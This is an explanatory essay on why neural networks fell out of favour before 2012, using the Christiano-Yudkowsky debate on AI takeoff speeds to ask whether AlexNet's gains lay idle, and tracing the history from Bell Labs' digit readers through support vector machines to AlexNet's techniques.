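# The neglect of neural networks before 2012 and whether it left easy gains in AI untaken

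## What it means to say that gains in neural networks lay idle

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Three researchers at the University of Toronto had trained it for about six days on two video-game graphics cards, after years in which most of their colleagues had dismissed neural networks. Perhaps the parts needed to do this had been available through the 1990s and 2000s, and a whole field left a large improvement untouched. Or perhaps it could not have been done much earlier, because some part was missing until shortly before 2012.

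The answer bears on a dispute about whether AI advances in small steps or in leaps. To follow the history or the dispute, a reader needs a rough idea of what neural networks do and why they use so much computing.

### How a neural network learns, and what the learning costs

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by adjustable numbers called weights. A unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to the sum (a common rule turns negative sums into zero and leaves other sums unchanged). It then passes the result to the next layer of units. The weights start out random, and training on examples gradually moves them towards values that give the right answers.

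A unit with a single weight of 0.5 and an input of 2 gives an output of 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the correct answer is 3, the squared error is 4. The slope of the error, meaning how fast it changes as the weight changes, is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. The slope is negative, so a larger weight would give a smaller error. Training therefore raises the weight by a small fraction of the slope's size. With a fraction of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.4 to 0.9, the output becomes 1.8 and the error falls to 1.44. More rounds bring the output up to 3.

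Weights in earlier layers are harder to adjust, because they affect the answer only through the layers after them. Backpropagation works out how each weight should change to reduce the error, going layer by layer from the output backwards. Suppose the input of 2 in the example came from an earlier unit, which had multiplied 1 by a weight of 2. At the start, the slope of the error with respect to the final output is 2 × (1 − 3) = −4. Multiplying that by 0.5, the weight it passes back through, and by 1, the earlier unit's input, gives a slope of −2 for the earlier weight. That weight should also rise, by 0.1. In a network with millions of weights, a single backward sweep gives the slope for all of them.

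For pictures, researchers mostly used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position. A filter five points square needs only 25 weights to detect a pattern, such as an edge, wherever it occurs, while a unit connected to every point of a grey picture 256 points square needs 65,536. Convolutional networks still require a lot of arithmetic. Applying one such filter at all of the roughly 63,500 positions in that picture takes about 1.6 million multiplications, and training runs through a great many pictures, many times over.

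A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip built for video games that does many calculations at once. This suits neural networks because the multiplications at different positions of a picture don't depend on one another. The standard measure of the work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number done each second, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. A training compute of 10^17 FLOP takes a little over a day on a machine that manages 10^12 FLOP/s. On a machine that manages 10^9 FLOP/s, it takes about three years, or a little over a day on a thousand such machines if the work divides well. So whether there was "enough computing" in, say, 1998 depends on how much a training run would have cost and how long researchers could wait for it.

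### Why competition might leave nothing cheap to find

The efficient-market argument holds that where many well-funded people compete, they quickly take the easy improvements, so progress comes in small steps. The name comes from finance, where the claim is that share prices leave no easy profits. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) applied this kind of reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is a written debate that reproduces much of the essay, with objections from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, between its paragraphs.

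Christiano argues that before anyone can build an extremely capable system, someone can build a slightly worse one. That system would already be worth a great deal, so somebody has a reason to pay for it as soon as they can. If a project can raise $X today for an AI able to take over the world, then six months ago it was almost certainly worth someone's while to raise $X/2 for a lesser version and collect the profits in between. The same reasoning applies to the lesser version and to the one before it, so each new system has a predecessor not far behind.

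The chain breaks if there is a "secret sauce", a single insight that makes everything work when nothing did before. Christiano thinks such cases are uncommon in the history of technology, and that AI applications have owed relatively little to key insights. He does think a feature can change very fast when nobody has been trying to improve it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post summarising the dispute, illustrates this with a company that designs brilliant products but has never had a sales department. On the day it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions. But this requires a chief executive who has overlooked an obvious source of profit for years, and Christiano does not expect AI companies to be run like that.

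Christiano qualifies this argument in his debate with Yudkowsky. Leading projects "have picked the low hanging fruit", he says, but it is easier to improve things on which people have spent little. He would be surprised to see $X of research produce something worth much more than $X, though a hand-picked success worth ten times its cost would not trouble him. In another conversation, with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, he says that big jumps turn up where few people work, usually at levels of performance that don't yet matter much, and that the lack of importance is closely tied to the lack of people.

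Yudkowsky replies that people are very often not concentrated in the right place. He says new technology tends to come from places where "investment wasn't dense enough to guarantee overlap". Many companies were spending billions on better software in the years before DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, but no other team of about fifteen with access to a large company's chips was building a similar system. He calls what such teams find "secrets", a word he borrows from the investor Peter Thiel for things that people could know but few yet do. He says no secrets would remain only if many powerful actors knew which path leads to AGI and how much it will be worth, could act on that knowledge, and had been doing so as early as possible. He has written fiction set in such a world, which would have had vaccine factories ready before Covid-19.

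He also doubts that even financial markets show this much foresight. In September 2021, he gave the example of the Chinese property company Evergrande, whose troubles he had read about weeks before share prices dipped sharply. Christiano replied that prices had fallen 1.5% over a few days, after drifting 2.5% over the preceding two weeks. Yudkowsky granted that a 2% move is close to noise but pointed to wider swings elsewhere. The example is thin evidence about markets. His other argument, about thresholds, seems to me stronger for the history of neural networks.

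A program can be useless until somebody learns of one missing trick and then work well at once, so a predecessor with 95% of the technology can have far less than 95% of the effect. Christiano accepts that this happens all the time to individual projects, but not at the state of the art, where someone will already have found the trick.

The years before 2012 can test both men's views because the outcome is known. If many capable groups were competing to make computers recognise pictures, and a cheap method far better than theirs sat unused for a decade, the efficient-market argument has a serious counterexample. If hardly anyone worked on neural networks, the proviso covers the case, though this depends on how broadly the field is defined, since machine learning as a whole may have been crowded even if few of its researchers worked on neural networks. The evidence could also count against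 Yudkowsky's view. A secret has to be something people could have known, and if the last missing part went on sale in 2010 and a team used it in 2012, there was hardly a secret to find.

### Four conditions for an idle gain

Whether either view survives depends on what "idle" means. An idle gain, in the strict sense, meets four conditions:

1. The ingredients existed: people could get hold of the method, the training examples and the computing.
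2. Together these cost less than the result was worth.
3. Someone could have recognised this at the time, from the evidence then at hand.
4. Nobody acted.

A gain that meets only the first two looks available in hindsight, while one that meets all four was recognisable at the time and people still did not take it. A gain visible only in hindsight may still cause a jump when someone stumbles on it, so it counts against a forecast of small steps but not against the claim that competitors take the gains they can see.

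In another part of the same debate between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, raises a related question. He asks whether there is a reachable algorithm, different from current ones, that reasons about science as well as a person does without enormous computing. Bensinger says that whether it exists is just a fact about the physical world. The same is true of whether there was a better way to recognise pictures in 1995. The number of people looking for a method affects the chance that someone finds it, but not whether it exists.

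An idle gain also differs from a discontinuity, which is a jump in performance measured by how many years of earlier progress it equals. If a score has been rising by two points a year and then gains ten at once, the jump equals five years of progress. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a page by the research group AI Impacts, gives this definition and describes the rate of large discontinuities across all technologies as extremely low. The measure leaves room for judgement. Christiano first put AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, about five years ahead of its nearest competition, but after reworking the ratings settled on roughly ten years ahead of schedule. A large jump also need not mean that a gain had lain idle, since it can come the month after the last thing it required becomes available.

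### Dating the gain by its last ingredient

A gain becomes available only when everything it requires is available. In a hypothetical case where the method dates from 1989, affordable computing from 2005 and a large enough set of labelled pictures from 2009, the gain became available in 2009 and had lain idle for at most three years by 2012. Counting from the method alone would give twenty-three years.

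The mistake is easy to make with AlexNet because its design was old. According to a short essay, *Nature of progress in Deep Learning*, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, would have easily recognised both the network's architecture and its training algorithm in 1989. The essay credits AlexNet's makers with the "final assembly", but gives most of the credit to the engineers who made chips faster and hard drives bigger, the people who built the image search that supplied the first labels and the online marketplace where paid workers cleaned them up, and the developers of GPUs and CUDA, the software for programming them.

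Some ingredients on that list can be made to order, though. No large set of labelled pictures existed in 1995, but someone convinced of its value might have paid people to label one. For such an ingredient, the question is what it would have cost, so it belongs under the second condition rather than the first. The same is true of computing, since a richer buyer can afford it years before a poorer one. A smaller gain may also need less of everything. The date on which a gain became available therefore depends on its size and the budget.

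A hardware overhang exists when computing is already affordable but the method that could benefit from it does not yet use it. Suppose a method needs 10^15 FLOP to give useful results, and a modest laboratory can already pay for 10^17. The first group to run the method seriously can immediately use a hundred times the computing needed for useful results, and onlookers see a sudden jump where there might have been gradual progress. However, an overhang concerns only computing. If nobody yet knows how to make the method work, even very cheap chips are not enough to produce the gain.

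The pseudonymous essayist gwern argues in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise* that, with the right techniques, researchers could have produced impressive neural network demonstrations on existing supercomputers quite a few years earlier. But in gwern's account, finding those techniques meant running many failed prototypes on the same expensive machines, and nobody would pay for that without seeing a demonstration first. If gwern is right, the price of AlexNet's final training run badly understates what the gain would have cost. For example, if a run costs $10,000 and finding the right techniques takes three hundred attempts, the total is $3 million, which someone has to agree to spend before seeing any result.

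On this account, the case for the recognition condition is even weaker. A very general method does badly while computers are weak and examples few, because researchers can get further by building their own knowledge of the problem into a narrower program. The narrower programs win, the general method loses its researchers, and its poor record then looks like a reason to ignore it, even as the computing it needs gets cheaper every year. An overhang builds up until a single GPU is enough to run experiments and beat the best existing results. gwern asks which graph of progress a sensible observer should have believed before that point, and cannot remember seeing one for neural networks.

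gwern goes as far as to say that no alternative history brings the success forward by decades, even with convolution or backpropagation in hand much earlier, because there would have been too little computing to run them on. The argument comes without prices or head-counts. It also assumes that rival methods really did starve neural networks of research, and that their record up to then really did look poor, which are matters of historical fact.

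## How neural networks fell out of favour, and how far

Whether gwern is right depends on what researchers did with neural networks between the 1980s and 2009, and on what results they had seen. Many did give up on neural networks in the second half of the 1990s, but they had better reasons than later accounts suggest. Others kept using neural networks, including banks, which were using them to read millions of cheques while academic interest moved elsewhere.

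Neural networks had already fallen from favour once. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the Mark I Perceptron, a machine that learned to tell simple images apart by adjusting a single layer of 512 weights. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) then showed how little a single layer can do. For example, it cannot learn to switch on only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Each input alone would have to push the sum over the unit's threshold, which cannot be below zero because the unit must stay off when both inputs are off. Both inputs together would then push the sum even further over the threshold, so the unit would switch on when it should stay off. Extra layers remove this limit, but nobody at the time knew an efficient way to train them. By the 1980s AI textbooks had stopped discussing neural networks, according to *Between the Booms*, a column by the historian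 Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM.

The revival came in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper on backpropagation in *Nature*. They were not the first to have the idea, but they made it widely known, and networks with several layers became fashionable while the rest of AI declined. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999, but this is poor evidence about neural networks, because the slump followed the collapse of the market for expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists. In 1994 the professor who led the AI group at Manchester University told Haigh, then a student there, that AI had perhaps three "islands of success", and that neural networks were the most recent.

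### The digit readers at Bell Labs

The best-known success of these years came from Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. Yann LeCun arrived there in 1988, after a year with Hinton in Toronto, and by 1989 he had trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits from American postal codes. He had 9,298 digits to work with, according to *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of the field that draws partly on interviews.

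*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) describes how the network grew over the following decade, from about 2,600 weights in the early LeNet-1 to about 60,000 in LeNet-5. LeNet-5 takes an image 32 pixels square and slides six small filters over it to produce six maps, each showing where one pattern occurs. It then shrinks each map by averaging blocks of two by two, because the exact position of a stroke matters little once the network has found it. A further layer of filters picks out combinations of these patterns, another round of averaging shrinks the maps again, and the last layers turn the result into a choice among ten digits.

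The group trained LeNet-5 on 60,000 digits and tested it on 10,000 others. It got 0.95% of the test digits wrong, against 1.7% for LeNet-1. When the researchers added 540,000 distorted copies of the training digits, the error fell to 0.8%. Training took two to three days on a single 200 MHz processor. In 1989 a network of this size would have needed several weeks of training and more examples than the group had, so they did not consider building one.

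A system for reading the amounts on cheques used the same kind of network. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, it read 82% correctly, misread 1% and rejected 17%, which had to be handled another way. Its predecessor also misread 1% but rejected 31%. NCR, a maker of banking equipment, put the system into its cheque readers, and American banks used it from June 1996.

The number of cheques LeCun's system read is less certain than the usual account suggests. LeCun and colleagues write "millions of checks per day" in one place and "millions of checks per month" in another. The often-repeated claim that the system at one point read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States comes from *Genius Makers*, a book by the journalist Cade Metz, quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. Even on the lowest of these figures, neural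 networks were in commercial use on a large scale.

Understanding AI says only that attempts to apply neural networks to larger and more complex pictures "didn't go well", but LeNet-5's training time suggests why. A 256-by-256-pixel photograph has 64 times as many pixels as a 32-by-32-pixel picture. If training time grew in proportion, two to three days would become four to six months, even with no additional filters or training examples.

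Examples were also scarce. The digit collection had about 6,000 for each digit, whereas Caltech 101, a standard photograph collection from the 2000s, had about 90 for each of its 101 categories, or 9,000 in all. A computer vision researcher whom Cardon and colleagues interviewed anonymously remembers LeCun saying that his ten-layer network did as well as the methods then in fashion. By this account, his hosts asked what was new about that, since the extra layers hadn't improved the results, and LeCun answered that there was too little data. LeCun had a point about the data, but his hosts had little reason to adopt a ten-layer network that only matched a simpler method, even if it would have done better with a hundred times the data.

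The work also lost its leader, LeCun, who quit working on neural networks between 1996 and 2002, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI*. In a post quoted in flyingpenguin's *ConvNets Patent by AT&T Bell Labs*, he explains that the lawyers had assigned the patents on convolutional networks to NCR, because NCR sold the products, and he felt he was no longer allowed to work on his own invention. He had also just become head of a department, and the internet was taking off, so he started a project on compressing images for the web. He adds that neural networks were becoming unpopular "anyways". In the popular version, he left instead because people held neural networks in contempt, and *The Oral History of AI* relates that he remembers a "black period" in which people mocked them.

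The patent record fits this. AI Archaeology's *Bell Labs Filed a Patent in 1989 That Described Weight Sharing* lists NCR Voyix, as the company is now called, among the current owners of a patent on which LeCun is one of four inventors. So LeCun's departure, one of the most prominent from the field, owed something to the unpopularity of neural networks and a good deal to a dispute over property. He did not leave the field completely, either. In *Image Processing Research Dept at AT&T Labs Research*, LeCun writes that much of the work and background of the department he led from 1996 to 2002 was in machine learning. One of its members was Vladimir Vapnik, a developer of the method that was pushing neural networks aside.

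### What support vector machines offered

A support vector machine treats each training example as a point in space, with its measurements as coordinates, and draws a boundary between two classes, such as threes and eights. If many boundaries would separate the classes, it uses the one with the widest empty strip around it. Example *i* has measurements *x_i* and a label *y_i* of +1 or −1. Training finds the weights *w* and offset *b* that make *w* as short as possible while keeping *y_i*(*w*·*x_i* + *b*) at 1 or more for every example. The width of the strip is 2 divided by the length of *w*, so the shortest *w* gives the widest strip.

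A straight boundary on raw pixel values is too crude for handwriting, and a simple linear program got 12% of the test digits wrong. Products of pixel values help because they show which pixels are dark together, but a picture of 28 by 28 pixels has about 308,000 products of two pixels, and vastly more of three or four. In the early 1990s researchers realised that they did not need to calculate these products. For example, if two pictures have two pixels each, (1, 2) and (3, 1), multiplying the matching pixels and adding gives 3 + 2 = 5, and the square of 5 is 25. Writing out every product of two pixels gives (1, 2, 2, 4) and (9, 3, 3, 1), and multiplying and adding those gives 9 + 6 + 6 + 4, which is also 25. The program can therefore get the effect of using all the products by multiplying and adding the matching pixels of a new picture and each of some stored training examples, called support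 vectors, and raising each result to a power.

Supporters of the method emphasized that its training problem is convex, meaning it is shaped like a single bowl, so any procedure that keeps going downhill reaches the bottom. The error of a neural network can have many hollows, and training may end in a poor one. A French neural network researcher told Cardon and colleagues in an interview that reviewers of submissions repeatedly complained that networks "aren't convex".

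This was a weak argument about accuracy even then, because finding the best solution to the training problem does not guarantee the fewest mistakes on new pictures. LeCun and colleagues had also noted that poor local minima did not seem to cause much trouble in practice, though they conceded that nobody could explain why. The guarantee was still useful, because anyone who ran a support vector machine on the same data with the same settings would get the same answer. By contrast, the anonymous vision researcher says that only five laboratories in the world knew how to make neural networks train properly.

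The theory of generalisation, meaning performance on examples outside the training set, also favoured support vector machines. In this theory, the gap between the error on new examples and the error on training examples is roughly *k*(*h*/*P*)^*α*, where *P* is the number of training examples, *h* is the capacity of the program (roughly, how complicated a pattern it can fit), *k* is a constant and *α* lies between 0.5 and 1. With four times as many examples, the gap shrinks to between a half and a quarter of its original size. A wide strip keeps capacity low however many products the boundary uses, so there was a theoretical reason to expect support vector machines to do well on new examples. A network with more weights than training examples seemed likely to do badly on them.

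The trouble that theory predicted for large networks did not appear when LeCun and colleagues trained a plain network, without convolution, on only 60,000 digits. The network had 1,000 units in its middle layer, and therefore about 795,000 weights. Its error rate was 4.5%, slightly lower than that of a network with 300 such units. They called it "somewhat of a mystery" that networks with so many weights did reasonably well. So by 1998 there was published evidence that the theory was a poor guide to large networks. But 4.5% was a bad score, and a reader who preferred the method backed by the theory gave up no accuracy on this test.

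Accuracy on modest amounts of data was a better reason. The following results were all available in 1998, and LeCun and colleagues put the uncertainty in the error rates at about 0.1 percentage points:

| Method | Errors on 10,000 test digits | Multiplications to read one digit |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 1.7% | about 100,000 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.95%, or 0.8% with distorted copies | about 400,000 |
| Support vector machine, standard form | 1.4%, or 1.1% in another version | about 14 million |
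| Support vector machine, reduced to fewer stored vectors | 1.1% | about 650,000 |
| "Virtual" support vector machine | 1.0%, later 0.8% | about 28 million |

Three LeNet-4 networks combined did best, with an error rate of 0.7%, but they misread only about ten fewer digits in 10,000 than the best support vector machine. The standard support vector machine came close without any built-in knowledge of images. It would have done just as well if someone had shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, which LeCun and colleagues thought remarkable. A support vector machine was the sensible choice for a researcher with a new problem, a few thousand examples and no idea what structure to build in.

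In the last column of the table, networks needed much less computation to run than most of the support vector machines. LeCun's group predicted that this advantage would become "more striking" as datasets grew. They were right, but in 1998 few people in computer vision had large datasets.

Support vector machines also needed less manual tuning, which was a very good reason to use them at the time. LeNet-5 had a hand-made table of which filters should read which maps, a schedule of five learning rates and a special method for setting each weight's step size. Testing a change to any of these could take days. In *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), Simard, Steinkraus and Platt of Microsoft blamed the slowing of research on the belief that training networks took "arcane black magic". They left out most of the usual tricks, used a simpler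 network and a new way of distorting the training digits, and got the error down to 0.4%, compared with 0.6% for the best support vector machine in their comparison. They suspected that some of the old tricks had been used only to cope with slow computers.

After that, the complaint about black magic was much weaker, at least for documents. But the new result was again about handwritten digits, which researchers already knew networks could read, so it gave specialists in photographs little reason to change methods.

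### How much neglect the evidence supports

The most specific sign of disfavour is a remark in the same paper. Simard and colleagues write that neural networks were "extremely popular" in the early 1990s but had lost favour in the past five years. They add that in 2000 the organisers of the Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS) conference pointed out that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. Mentioning support vector machines, or either of two families of statistical methods, in the title correlated with acceptance.

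The remark is second-hand, though, and omits the size of the correlation and the number of submissions. It also doesn't show that referees were prejudiced. By 2000 the newest ideas may have been in other areas, and papers on neural networks may have included more routine applications, which referees would have rejected whatever the title. The remark is decent evidence that networks had gone out of fashion at the conference, but weak evidence that good papers on them could not get accepted.

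The evidence that neural networks were rejected outright is mainly people's recollections. The anonymous vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that until 2010 nobody who worked on neural networks could publish a paper. He says that CVPR, a leading conference on computer vision, turned LeCun's papers down, and that when LeCun visited his laboratory nobody wanted to eat with him. Taken literally, the claim about publishing is false. The 1998 paper on LeNet-5 appeared in the *Proceedings of the IEEE* by invitation, and the Microsoft paper of 2003 appeared at a document-analysis conference with "Convolutional Neural Networks" in its title. The researcher also says that Hinton locked a student in a room until the 2012 network worked, so his account is probably best read as evidence of the mood among vision researchers. Fei-Fei Li, who ran the contest that AlexNet won, describes a similar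 mood. In a memoir quoted by Understanding AI, she recalls that most of her colleagues saw the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass".

In 2007, after NIPS refused papers by the group around Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, the group held its own meeting at a hotel in Vancouver, with transport for participants, according to Cardon and colleagues. In a talk called "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?", LeCun presented results in which networks beat support vector machines. He argued that if experience shows that a method works and theory offers no guarantee for it, the theory is at fault. Despite the refusals, the group was a minority that could still draw an audience to its own meeting alongside a major conference.

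Money is harder to measure. Cardon and colleagues describe institutional support between 1995 and 2007 as very rare, and say that the group depended exclusively on the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which backed it from 2004, but they give no sums. "Exclusively" is an overstatement, since AT&T employed LeCun until 2002, and he, Hinton and Bengio all later held university posts. Jürgen Schmidhuber also led another group in Lugano, Switzerland. CIFAR seems to have helped keep a small, scattered circle together when few other funders were interested.

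Publication and citation data seem at first to contradict the claim that neural networks fell out of favour. Cardon and colleagues searched the Web of Science, a database of journal articles, and found 106,278 publications on neural networks up to early 2018, against 65,522 on AI based on logic and hand-written rules. By their citation-based measure, neural networks overtook the rule-based approach in the mid-1990s, just as the period of neglect is supposed to have begun.

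Both can be true. The search would catch a chemist or an engineer who used an "artificial neural network" to fit some data, and it compares networks with expert systems, not with support vector machines. The total also includes the boom after 2012. The count shows that neural networks stayed in wide use across the sciences, but gwern's argument depends on what share of machine learning researchers were trying to improve them, which the count doesn't measure.

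Industry remained open to neural networks. In 1998 LeCun and colleagues wrote that a large proportion of commercial programs for reading text from images used networks trained with backpropagation. In 2003 Microsoft's researchers were considering using theirs for faxes and for handwriting on tablet computers.

Some speech researchers also kept using neural networks, as part of hybrid systems. In these systems, a neural network estimated which speech sound each short slice of a recording contained. A hidden Markov model, a statistical model of which sounds and words tend to follow one another, was then used to find the most likely sentence. Hybrids remained a minority approach through the 1990s. The main approach, from IBM's work in the 1970s to dictation programs for home computers at the end of the 1990s, relied on hidden Markov models and large amounts of text, as Communications of the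 ACM describes. So speech laboratories had people who knew how to train neural networks, but the networks led to no breakthrough there until 2009.

Teaching lagged behind research in both directions. Manchester put neural networks into its main second-year AI courses in the mid-1990s, around the time specialists were starting to move away from them. In autumn 2008, a graduate student in Princeton's AI course got one lecture on them. He writes in Understanding AI that the lecture and the textbook left him thinking the subject had become "a backwater".

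Neglect is therefore too strong a word for neural networks as a whole. Thousands of people used them, and companies sold them. They were out of fashion in machine learning research from about the late 1990s, which made it harder for their supporters to publish and recruit, but the work never stopped. The neglect was most nearly complete in research on recognising objects in photographs, where AlexNet would later improve accuracy sharply. Few people in that field knew how to train a large network, and most of the others had seen no result on photographs that would make them want to learn.

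## Which methods and training data were missing, and when each could be had

Vision researchers already had backpropagation and convolution in 1990, but AlexNet used several other things as well. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 60 million weights. For most of its unusual features, they report the effect on top-1 error, the share of test images for which the network's first guess is wrong. We can therefore ask how much each of these features helped and how early someone could have used it.

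### Rectified units

Krizhevsky and his co-authors rank the rectified linear unit, which turns negative sums into zero, as the most important of these features. Networks of the 1980s mostly used an S-shaped curve instead, such as the sigmoid or the hyperbolic tangent (tanh). The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any sum *x* into a number between 0 and 1, while tanh has the same shape but runs from −1 to 1.

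Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of every unit it passes back through, and the slope of a sigmoid is never more than 0.25. AlexNet has seven hidden layers between the picture and the final output. If those layers used sigmoids and every weight on the path were 1, the signal would shrink to at most 0.25^7, or about 0.00006, of its original size. Weights of 4 would cancel this shrinkage where a unit's summed input is zero, but larger weights also produce larger sums, and at a sum of 4 the slope is only 0.018. A rectified unit has a slope of 1 for every positive sum, so the signal can pass back through seven active units without shrinking.

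Researchers in 1990 had a partial remedy in tanh, which LeCun's group used in 1989. Its slope reaches 1 at a sum of zero but falls to 0.07 at a sum of 2, so large sums still greatly weaken the signal.

Krizhevsky and colleagues measured the difference by training a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes. The network reached 25% error on the training pictures six times faster with rectified units than with tanh. At that ratio, AlexNet's five to six days of training would have taken about a month, though the ratio varies between networks. The researchers write that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older units.

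The gain in accuracy was smaller. In *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011) compared the two kinds of unit in networks with three hidden layers and no convolution. Networks with rectified units misclassified 1.43% of handwritten digits, and those with tanh units 1.57%. On CIFAR-10 the error rates were 50.9% and 52.6%. So rectified units mainly saved computing, and a researcher with six times the computing power could have done without them.

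Vinod Nair and Hinton brought rectified units into image recognition in 2010, but Glorot and colleagues cite studies from 1996 and 1998 that had already used them in networks whose units feed back into one another. A rectified unit takes one line of code, but researchers in 1990 had no reason to try it, since a unit that passes back no signal for negative sums seems likely to learn badly. Glorot and colleagues tested this concern by comparing rectified units with a smoothed version. Without pretraining, the smoothed version did worse on all four of their image collections.

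### Starting weights

A network can also lose its signal because its initial random weights are too small. Glorot and Bengio (2010) calculated this loss in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*. Researchers commonly drew the weights of a unit with *n* inputs evenly from the range −1/√*n* to 1/√*n*. Numbers drawn evenly between −*a* and *a* have a variance (a measure of spread) of *a*²/3, so each weight has a variance of 1/(3*n*), and the variances of the unit's *n* weights add up to 1/3. Each layer therefore passes on only a third of the variance it receives. After five layers, 1/243 of the variance is left, so a typical signal has shrunk to about a sixteenth of its original size.

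They propose drawing the weights from between ±√6/√(*n* + *m*), where *m* is the number of units in the layer itself. For layers of equal width, this range is √3 times the old one, and the variances of the weights into each unit add up to 1. With 1,000 units in each layer, the limit rises from 0.032 to 0.055.

Glorot and Bengio tried this on networks with five hidden layers of 1,000 units. On an artificial task, naming the one or two shapes in a picture, the new weights cut the tanh network's error from 27.2% to 15.6%. A sigmoid network got 82.6% wrong, close to guessing among the nine possible answers, because the outputs of its last hidden layer soon fell to zero and let hardly any signal through. The new weights helped much less on real pictures, where error fell from 55.9% to 52.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 1.76% to 1.64% on handwritten digits.

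AlexNet did not use the formula. Krizhevsky and colleagues drew their starting weights from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01 and gave some units a positive constant so that they would start out active. In a companion paper from the same laboratory, *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues report that they tried different spreads until one worked, which usually took a few attempts. Researchers could have done the same in 1990, provided an attempt did not take weeks. LeCun's 1989 network already scaled its starting weights to the number of inputs.

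### Dropout, pooling and distorted pictures

The same companion paper introduced dropout, the one method on the list that clearly came late. A large network can memorise its training pictures and do worse on new ones, a failure known as overfitting. A label chosen from 1,000 options carries about ten bits of information, so 1.2 million labelled pictures supply about 12 million bits. That is far too little to determine 60 million weights, and many settings of the weights will fit the training pictures almost perfectly.

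Dropout counters this by switching off half the units in a layer at random each time the network sees a training picture. A unit can no longer depend on particular other units, so it has to detect something useful in many different combinations. Testing uses all the units, with their outgoing weights halved because twice as many are active. Dropout roughly doubles training time.

On the pictures from the 2010 ImageNet contest, a network that Hinton and colleagues trained on a single GPU beat the older methods only when it used dropout. Its top-1 error was 42.4% with dropout and 48.6% without it. The contest winner in 2010 had an error of 47.1%, and by 2011 another group had reached 45.7% without a neural network. According to an appendix, the version without dropout also lacked two large layers, because they overfitted badly without it, so the figures compare the best network the researchers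 could build with dropout to the best they could build without it.

The remaining features each did less, at least where anyone measured them:

- **Max-pooling** shrinks a map of filter outputs by keeping the largest number in each small block, where LeNet-5 took the average. A block holding 0, 0, 0 and 8 becomes 8 instead of 2, so one strong detection survives. It dates from the early 1990s, when a vision program called Cresceptron used it. AlexNet's blocks also overlap, which cut the error by 0.4 percentage points. Krizhevsky and colleagues did not report what taking the maximum was worth compared with averaging.
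- **Response normalisation** divides each filter's output by a measure of how active neighbouring filters are at the same position. It was worth 1.4 points, and a related scheme had appeared in 2009.
- **Distorted copies** enlarge the training set. AlexNet cut pieces 224 pixels square out of pictures 256 pixels square and mirrored half of them. With 32 positions in each direction this makes 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 versions of every picture, though they are far from independent. Shifting the colours took off at least another point.

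Krizhevsky and colleagues write that without cropping and mirroring the training images, overfitting would have forced them to use much smaller networks, though no figure exists for the effect of these two steps alone. LeCun's group was training on distorted images of digits by 1998, so altering training images was not new either.

Convolution, an older method, may have mattered more than all of these. The network without convolution that Glorot and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 got about half the test pictures wrong, while a convolutional network that Hinton and colleagues trained without dropout got 16.6% wrong. Convolution may not explain the whole difference, because the second network also had pooling and normalisation, and the two groups split the pictures differently. Still, the gap of 34 points is far larger than any improvement attributed to the methods of 2010 to 2012.

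### The detour through pretraining

Between 2006 and about 2011 many specialists thought they had to prepare a deep network one layer at a time before training it on labels. Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh showed how to do this in 2006, which Glorot and colleagues call a breakthrough.

In their own version, the first layer receives pictures with a random quarter of the pixels blanked out. Training adjusts its weights, without using labels, until a temporary output layer can restore the missing pixels. The first layer's outputs then become the inputs to the second layer, which is trained in the same way, and so on for each later layer. Finally, ordinary backpropagation trains the whole stack on labelled examples. By then the weights already respond to strokes and edges, so backpropagation has useful features to refine.

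Glorot and Bengio write that, as far as they could tell, deep networks "were not successfully trained" before 2006. That is true of networks made of ordinary layers, but not of convolutional ones such as LeNet-5. People came to believe that networks in general could not learn from random starting weights, though the evidence concerned only networks made of ordinary layers.

Pretraining became dispensable once researchers had rectified units and enough labels. Glorot and colleagues trained the same networks with and without it:

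| Collection | Training examples | Error with pretraining | Error without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 50,000 | 1.20% | 1.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50.0% | 50.9% |
| Toys on cluttered backgrounds | about 233,000 | 16.5% | 16.4% |
| Distorted characters | about 82 million | 32.9% | 32.6% |

Unsupervised pre-training helped a little on the two small datasets and not at all on the two large ones. AlexNet's developers left it out to keep their experiments simple, although they still expected it to help.

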